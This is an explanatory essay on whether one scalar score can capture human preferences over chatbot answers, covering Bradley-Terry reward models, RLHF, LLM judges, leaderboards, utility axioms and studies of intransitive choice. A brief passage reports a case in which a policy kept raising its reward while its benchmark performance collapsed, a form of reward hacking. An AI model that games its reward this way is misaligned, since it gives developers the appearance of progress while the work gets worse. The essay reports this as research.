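# Can a single score represent human preferences over open-ended responses?

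## What does it mean to give a response a single score?

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and most people encounter one as a chatbot. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then train it again so that its answers suit the people who read them. The second stage requires a measure of how good an answer is, usually a single number learned from people's choices between pairs of answers.

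The hope that human wants fit on one scale is much older than computers. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert traces it from the Port-Royal Logic of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains to the utility theory of the 1940s. That theory showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising one number. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for people comparing chatbot answers, but developers still fit such a number.

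A prompt is the text that a user types, such as "I lent a friend 400 euros in the spring and she has never mentioned it since. How do I bring it up?" A response is one complete answer to a prompt, and here are three plausible ones. Response A is two short, warm paragraphs and ends with a text message the user could send tonight. Response B bluntly tells the user, in two sentences, to ask for the money by Friday and to stop lending to friends. Response C fills a page. It says the friend may be short of money, warns that the friendship may suffer, and suggests a written repayment plan. None of the three is wrong. A score is a single real number that some method must assign to each response.

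### From choices to scores

Raters, the people who compare or grade responses, rarely assign the score themselves. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Nathan Lambert thinks these comparisons are worth collecting because people can make them even when they couldn't write a good answer themselves. Some teams have raters rank more responses at once. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine responses give 36 comparisons.

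The choices train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the model's internal state at the end of the response and puts out one number. What ties the number to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

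where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability: equal scores give one half, and the probability creeps towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

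Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.0, B a score of 0.3 and C a score of −0.5.

| Pair | Score difference | Probability that the first wins | Loss if the first wins | Loss if the second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| B against C | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| A against C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

If a rater picks C over A, the loss is 1.70, compared with 0.20 for the expected choice, and training moves the two scores closer together. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who made that choice. A difference of 0.7 between the scores of A and B is therefore correct if A wins about 67 times in 100.

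Adding 10 to every score would not change anything in the table, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 1.0 is therefore no evidence that A is a good answer, since all three might be poor. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can also differ from one prompt to the next. This means a 1.0 on the loan question need not mean the same thing as a 1.0 on a gardening question.

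Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about raters that is sufficient for the formula to hold. Each response has a fixed value, which each rater perceives with a personal error, and the rater picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the rater's two errors follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a slightly different model that dates back to Louis Thurstone in 1927. The choice of distribution is therefore partly a matter of convenience, but the fixed value is a much stronger assumption.

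Sun and colleagues also point out that a typical dataset has far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. The reward model instead computes scores from the text. If responses like A tend to beat responses like C, it can apply that pattern to responses that no rater has seen.

### Order, choice shares and strength

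People who use scores make three different claims with them, often without saying which. One concerns order: A's 1.0 and B's 0.3 mean that people prefer A to B. Another concerns choice shares: the difference of 0.7 means that A wins about 67 comparisons in 100. The most ambitious concerns strength: A is better than B by nearly as much as B is better than C, since the differences are 0.7 and 0.8. (All of them presuppose that the choices fit on a line in the first place, which they do not if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

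Doubling the scores to 2.0, 0.6 and −1.0 keeps the responses in the same order but raises the predicted choice shares from 0.67, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.80, 0.83 and 0.95. Enough comparisons of the same pairs would show which set of scores fits better.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof that no number of comparisons can establish how strongly a person prefers one response to another. Two language models might differ on only two prompts, with the first model answering a question about a loan better and the second answering a question about chest pain better. Two users agree on which response is better in each case, but one cares more about the loan question and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the chest pain question and prefers the second. Their comparisons of the responses are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons must recommend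 the same model to both, and one of them will get the model they like less.

Some raters report how strongly they prefer one response to another. Anthropic's early raters, for example, marked their preferences on an eight-point scale. Meta used this kind of information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. If the chosen response had a grade of 5 and the rejected one a grade of 2, the margin might be 3, and the reward model had to push the two scores further apart to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, and Lambert describes the common practice as reducing every graded judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting scores can reflect strength of preference only through how often people agreed.

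### Where the number goes

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, which means generating several responses to a prompt, scoring them all and showing the user the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses; Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, recommends drawing 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Choosing among responses to one prompt requires only that the scores put them in the right order, but choosing across prompts also requires scores for different prompts to be comparable. In Lambert's toy example with five prompts, keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another, and he warns that this can favour easy prompts. The free constant makes the problem worse, because comparisons within prompts don't determine how scores for different prompts line up.

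Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes heavier demands. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ holds the policy near the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy that strikes the best balance for a prompt $x$:

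$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A, B or C. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes A 58% of the time, B 29% and C 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, doubling them raises A's share from 58% to 77% without changing how the responses rank.

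Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking, since any increasing transformation of the true scores has the same best response. This is right for best-of-N sampling, but in the RLHF formula the size of the differences between scores determines how often users see each response. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly but distorts those differences would therefore train a different policy than the true scores would.

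Leaderboards apply the same mathematics to whole models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a Bradley-Terry fit turns these votes into ratings. The company released its ranking code, including a version that adjusts for style, when it was named LMArena. Each model gets one score across whatever prompts visitors bring, and the data are plentiful. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

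### The scorers now in use

Some developers have stopped using reward models that output a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replaced them with a judge, a language model that reasons about a response to evaluate it, and used rubrics (written criteria) to guide the training data. The same network generates and judges responses, and DeepSeek trains both skills together. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies such judges as "generative" reward models because they give their verdicts as text.

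*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia turns a judge's assessment into a number. The judge reads two responses, reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, grades each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The ranking is used only to break ties. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranges the responses in a ring, compares each with its two neighbours, and averages its scores. It then adds an adjustment that favours shorter responses, so the final score also reflects Nvidia's preference for brevity. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using the same kind of judge to compare every pair.

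These numbers are still single scores, but they are not Bradley-Terry scores. Nvidia's judge is trained to reproduce grades, and nothing in that training makes a one-point lead in helpfulness correspond to a fixed chance of winning a comparison. Some systems combine a judge with a conventional reward model. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the judge writes its own rubrics, assesses each response and grades it from 0 to 10, and the reward model then processes the whole text and derives its own scores.

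Sources disagree on whether judges score better than the models they replace. According to Lambert's textbook, judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models on standard tests, while Nvidia cites several studies in which they generalise better and are harder to exploit. On stories, judges have a clear lead. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a judge built for the purpose agreed with expert annotators on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry reward model and about 50% for guessing.

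### Why open-ended responses are harder to score

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can score responses to it without relying on anyone's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with such a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as positive if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

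The loan question has no answer key, and neither does Lambert's request to two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One chatbot wrote tidy rhymes about a fish with an ocean in her heart, and the other wrote a looser piece with a joke about three-second memories. A reader can prefer either without making a mistake. Code can check parts of an open-ended response. If the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase, a program can verify the lowercase. Nvidia rewards structured output for fitting the required format but doesn't score its content. Raters judge the rest, and Lambert writes that their single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

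Tasks with checkable answers also help expose a bad scorer. In *R-Align* (2026), two RLHF runs used different judges with similar accuracy on standard tests. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but under one judge, the policy's average score on a set of benchmarks that included science and code collapsed.

Creative writing has no such check, so Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large judge to serve as the reference for good stories. It learned from pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that had more votes counted as the better one, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges then learned to imitate it, some reasoning before their verdict and some answering at once. At every size, the reasoning judges matched the reference more often on a fixed set of stories. But they were usually worse for training policies.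 In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the reference. With mid-sized judges and policies, the peak was 961 on a chess-style scale when the judge answered at once and 803 when it reasoned first. The reference also answers without reasoning, so it may share some biases with the judges that answered at once, and the two kinds of judge were trained differently. When Raychev and colleagues tried a different model as the reference, the result was inconclusive.

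## Which preferences can be written as one number per response?

Reward models, judges and leaderboards all give responses numerical scores. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Human preferences may lack this structure, and when they do, no amount of data will yield a score that reproduces them. How much structure preferences need depends on whether developers want the score to represent the order in which people rank responses, how often people choose one over another, or how strongly they prefer it.

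### Order

A score correctly orders the possible responses to a prompt for one person if A's score is at least as high as B's exactly when the person finds A at least as good as B. The number of possible responses is finite because a language model has a finite vocabulary and developers cap the length of its responses, so such a score exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two responses or judge them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

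If a score represents a user's preferences, those preferences must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as high as" is transitive. Conversely, if the preferences are complete and transitive, we can score each response by counting the responses it is at least as good as, including itself. If a user ranks the loan responses A, B, C from best to worst, their scores are 3, 2 and 1. If response X is at least as good as response Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as every response in Y's count, so X scores at least as high. If X is strictly better, X's count also includes X itself, which Y's count does not, so X scores higher.

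These counts give only the order, so 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well. Economists call this way of ranking options ordinal utility theory, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes it as the account of choice for people who face no risk or uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because a person may never have formed a judgement about some pairs of options.

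Transitivity is stricter than it looks because it also applies to ties. Suppose a response goes through a hundred small edits, such as changing one word, and a user sees no difference between each version and the next. If the user's preferences are transitive, they must also see no difference between the first version and the last.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences would lose money. Gustafsson (2022) sets out the trades in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose a user starts with response A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and the user accepts both times. The trader then offers A in exchange for B and one cent. The user accepts because getting A instead of B is worth more than a cent to them, and ends up with the original response and one cent less.

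*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) notes that critics have disputed both that such a person is open to exploitation and that this makes the person irrational. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the argument assumes the user treats every trade as the last one. A user who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards. Anyone holding B will pay to get A, so swapping C for B means swapping C for A minus a cent, which is a bad deal for someone who prefers C to A. The user therefore takes C, stops there and loses nothing. Defenders of the argument have designed other sequences that also exploit forward-looking people, but these need further assumptions about how people plan. Gustafsson, for instance, argues against resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and sticking to it.

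The money-pump argument also applies only to cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C violates transitivity without a cycle, and no score can represent those preferences either. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's attempt to extend the argument to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries, which requires an extra principle about choice under risk.

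The money-pump argument has less force for raters than for traders, because a rater doesn't trade on their verdicts and so loses no money by having cyclic preferences. At most, the argument shows that a rational person avoids such preferences, not that actual raters do. It also doesn't apply to the majority preferences of a group, which can be cyclic even when each rater's preferences are consistent.

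### Choice shares

Raters disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices, so developers often want a score to predict shares as well as an order. The log-odds of A over B are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons that A wins. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal $r_A - r_B$. Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

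Shares that fit the model must therefore have log-odds that sum to zero around every loop. The converse also holds, as long as no response wins every comparison against another (which would make the log-odds infinite). We can score one response 0 and score every other response by its log-odds against that one. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, these scores predict every remaining pair correctly.

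*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the test to a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Each step has log-odds of log 2, so the loop sums to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Preferences can also fail the test when the order is clear. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 90% of comparisons. A 90% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2 in log-odds, so matching the first two rates puts A about 4.4 above C. The model then predicts that A beats C in about 99% of comparisons, not 90%. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted scores miss all three rates, predicting 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 96% for A over C.

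| A over B | B over C | A over C | Loop sum | Order in the shares | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0 | A, B, C | 0.67, 0.69, 0.82 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.08 | none | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | A, B, C | 0.84, 0.84, 0.96 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 2.94 | A, B, C | 0.39, 0.79, 0.71 |

In the last row, the fitted scores get even the order wrong. A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate, which is 55% for A and 70% for B. The fitted scores therefore put B first and predict that A beats B only 39% of the time. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) reports this failure in three-player games of the same form, across a wide range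 of win rates. A score that gives the right order exists here, but Bradley-Terry training would not find it even with more data, because the error comes from the formula and not from the sampling.

Sun and colleagues assume that the further apart two responses are in true score, the more often raters pick the better one, which rules this case out. They don't say how fast the share rises. The 90% shares fit this assumption if raters' accuracy levels off at 90%, but the last row does not. A is further from C than B is, so A should beat C at least as often as B does, but A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 95%.

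Loops also leave some training loss that no scoring can remove. Dong and colleagues prove that, for scores within a mild bound, this loss grows at least in proportion to the average squared loop sum, with less weight on loops that contain a lopsided pair. How many loops matter depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes responses. A reward model computes its score from an internal summary of the text, and must give two responses the same score if their summaries match. A coarse summary merges responses that raters would tell apart, which can hide cycles that a finer summary would expose. In experiments with people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A larger or better-informed reward model therefore does not remove the problem, and can reveal more of it.

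### Strength

Even scores that perfectly fit how often raters prefer each response would not measure how much better one response is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, one that fixes an obvious spelling error and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would pick the better response nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large.

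In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure the strength of a preference using choices between lotteries. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains the construction. The best option has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. For any option in between, the utility is the probability of getting the best option in a lottery over best and worst that the person finds exactly as good. Suppose the user with the loan question can either receive B for certain or press a button that returns A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.3$, B has a utility of 0.3. The step from B up to A is then worth 0.7 to her, more than twice as much as the step from C up to B.

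Such choices can test whether the Bradley-Terry scores measure strength of preference, which comparisons cannot do. The reward model in the earlier example scored A, B and C at 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, so B is 53% of the way from C to A. If those scores measured strength, the user would be indifferent between B and the button when the button had a 53% chance of returning A. A user who is indifferent at 30% could produce exactly the same comparisons.

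Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a person's choices between lotteries maximize the expected value of some utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so ratios of differences are meaningful. Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries as well as to single responses. Continuity requires a break-even probability like the 0.3 above. It fails if a response is so bad that the user would accept no chance of it, however small. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries never reverses the preference between them. For example, if the user prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

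Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so switching preferences violates independence. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps he considers compelling, but his case for continuity is weaker.

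Utilities inferred from choices between lotteries also mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. A user who dislikes gambling will demand a high chance of A before giving up a certain B for a gamble between A and C, even if she thinks B is only slightly better than C.

Strength of preference might also be measured in money. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, the amounts should follow a logistic distribution, but they clustered more tightly around the centre. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This is some evidence that choices don't fully capture how strong a preference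 is, though the first model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

When the preferences come from many people, the share of raters who choose each response may not even show which of two responses does more good overall. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that this can happen unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the strength of preference. The logistic curve flattens out, so a rater with a very strong preference moves the share hardly more than one with a moderate preference.

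### When can a reward express a goal?

Reinforcement learning rests on a broader claim, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when this is true. It starts from preferences over histories (complete records of what an agent saw and did) and over lotteries between histories.

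If a person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history can be given a utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change may require the whole history up to that point. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward can depend only on the latest step if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, this axiom requires that when two histories are equally likely, the person does not care which of them begins with a given extra step, even if one history is much better than the other. Other forms allow later rewards to count for less.

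Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a closely related result by adding conditions one at a time. If the past never changes which future a person prefers, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards requires the stronger condition that the past doesn't change how much better one future is than another.

A single response gets only one score, so there is no sum over time and the four original axioms are enough. In a conversation, a second answer that repeats the first is worth less than it would be alone, so scoring each answer in isolation and adding the scores would overstate their combined value. A reward model that reads the whole conversation can account for the repetition because its reward can depend on the history.

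The four axioms still exclude some goals that a developer might reasonably have. Bowling and colleagues use the example of constraints. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety rating is at least zero:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Q | 3 | −1 | no |
| Half P, half R | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half Q, half R | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

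R is a very cautious policy with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety rating of 1. The developer prefers P to Q, but prefers the mixture containing Q to the one containing P, which violates independence. No single score per response, averaged over the responses a policy gives, can express this goal for every set of policies. Bowling and colleagues don't conclude that such goals are mistaken, and they distinguish people's goals from people's behaviour, which is often inconsistent. Their theorem gives the conditions a goal must meet before a reward can express it. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down a reward should know what they are giving up.

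### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. They call their condition order consistency, meaning that the learned score must rank any two responses as the true score does, even if the responses answer different prompts. They compare reward models to classifiers, such as those used for images, which people value for accuracy even though their probabilities are often overconfident. On this view, Bradley-Terry is only one way to train a reward model. Developers could instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

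*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect rankings is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. In RLHF, the size of the reward differences also matters, as the derivation of the best policy in *EXACT* (2026) shows. At the optimum, $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Training to this optimum therefore multiplies the ratio of response A's probability to response B's by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. The ranking alone determines the policy only as $\beta$ approaches zero, when the top response takes all the probability.

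Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much the spacing between scores can matter. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Few users would notice the difference, but with $\beta = 1$, training on Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. They replaced each score with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which keeps the order of responses to a prompt and cuts that factor to 1.01. In their experiments with a small Google model, policies trained on the transformed scores won more comparisons for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Other language models judged those comparisons, so the gain for human readers is less certain.

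The spacing of scores also affects how fast training works. The usual algorithms sample some responses and raise the probability of those that score above average. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the probabilities change little at each step, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a given improvement takes grows without limit as the variance of the scores shrinks, and that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

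Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model (the policy) with 2.8 billion parameters, with an existing reward model standing in for human judgement. One of their reward models ranked responses exactly as the existing model did but gave most of them similar scores. Five others, trained in the usual way, ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own responses correctly but spread their scores more widely. All the scores were put on a common scale so that differences in units wouldn't affect the comparison. The policy improved significantly more slowly when trained with the reward model that ranked perfectly. Across the reward models they tried, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where policies trained on inaccurate scores stopped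 improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

The strength of a preference also matters when a policy trains on many prompts at once, because improving on one, such as the loan question, can make the policy worse on another, such as the chest pain question. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. We cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the improvements outweighed the declines.

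Even the order of models on a fitted leaderboard depends on the margins of victory and on which other models are competing. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-copies of a competitor can distort Elo ratings, the chess system that uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Suppose model A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 75%. If every pair meets equally often, A leads with an average win rate of 60% to B's 57.5%. If C's developer then adds a nearly identical model, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63%. B takes first place, although A still beats every other model head to head.

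## Are one person's preferences consistent enough to score?

No score can represent cyclic preferences, but it is hard to tell whether people really have them, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A person whose choices form a cycle may have changed their mind halfway or misread one of the options. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about how to distinguish real cycles from changes of mind and mistakes. Most of their evidence comes from choices between gambles, which an experimenter can vary in small steps and offer to the same person dozens of times.

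### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Tversky (1969) set out to show in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that some preference cycles are predictable. He built five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Tversky expected some people to ignore the 1/24 difference between neighboring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the 4/24 difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds. These people would prefer each gamble to the next one in the list, but the last to the first.

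*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure. Eighteen students took a short pretest, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. One student chose the gamble with the bigger prize in 75–85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time.

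Tversky turned such shares into preferences by majority, so a student prefers A to B if they choose A more than half the time. These preferences are transitive if a student who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time, a condition known as weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky found that five of the eight students violated it by more than chance would explain. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his statistical test and found only one such student. Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods, count three.

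### When a person's order changes

Even a clear majority cycle doesn't prove the person ever had cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. Each day she ranks the places by distance, and such a ranking can't be cyclic, but her majority choices over the term form a cycle.

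The user with the loan question could do the same. When she wants to settle the matter tonight, she ranks the responses A, B, C, because A includes a message she can send. When she is angry with her friend, she ranks the blunt B first, then C with its repayment plan, then the warm A. When she is afraid of losing the friendship, she ranks them C, A, B. If the three moods are equally common, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

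Moving between orders can't produce just any shares, however. In a strict order of three responses, at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, since all three together would make a cycle and so would their three opposites. Averaging over a person's moods gives

$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

This is called the triangle inequality because the lower bound means that the share for A over C can't exceed the sum of the shares for A over B and B over C, just as one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined. With up to five options, shares that satisfy the inequality for every three options always fit some mixture of orders.

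The loan user's shares failed the loop test for Bradley-Terry scores, but they add up to exactly 2, so they just satisfy the triangle inequality. A separate score for each mood would predict every one of her choices, whereas a single score that ignores her mood can't reproduce even her majority preferences. A person's preferences can therefore be transitive at every moment without fitting one fixed score over time. However, any shares that fit the Bradley-Terry model also satisfy the triangle inequality.

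When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight students had shares outside the bounds, but only one student's shares were further outside than chance would explain. They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices from other studies. Four broke the bounds significantly, about as many as a 5% false alarm rate would produce. However, these sets pooled the choices of many people, so they are weak evidence about any individual. Fewer studies followed individuals closely, and their results were mixed. One found significant violations in 4 of 12 birds, and another found none in five people.

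Regenwetter and colleagues therefore repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no pretest, adding two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two significantly violated the triangle inequality. Both came from the same student, who looks like a real exception. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it would probably have found more if large violations had been common.

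Other statistical methods give less support to transitivity. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of Tversky's eight students. Ranyard and colleagues report that such analyses found the same for about a quarter of participants across four later versions of the experiment.

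| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | Students with majority cycles | Students who break the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | not tested | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | not recounted |

### Errors that look like cycles

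Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak, but objects that choice shares can't settle the question either way. Suppose a person answers all three questions in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choices. Every block contains a cycle, but the three shares are all 66%, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The loan user's shares are almost the same, although she never has a cyclic preference.

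The test can also fail someone whose preferences are perfectly transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second professor, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. This professor therefore chooses C over A 30% of the time, and the three shares in the inequality (90%, 90% and 30%) add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. No mixture of orders can produce these shares, so they conclude that the professor's rationality is open to question. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gets the same shares from a person with one fixed order, A, B, C, who makes a mistake 10% of the time on each of the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the last.

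His remedy is to ask each question twice within a session and look at whole patterns of answers. He assumes that a person's true preferences, whether or not they are transitive, stay fixed for the session, so any reversal is an error. If a person errs with probability $e$ on a given question, independently each time, their two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a person who reverses 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%. Once he knows the error rates, he can use the frequencies of the answer patterns to work out how often the underlying preferences are cyclic.

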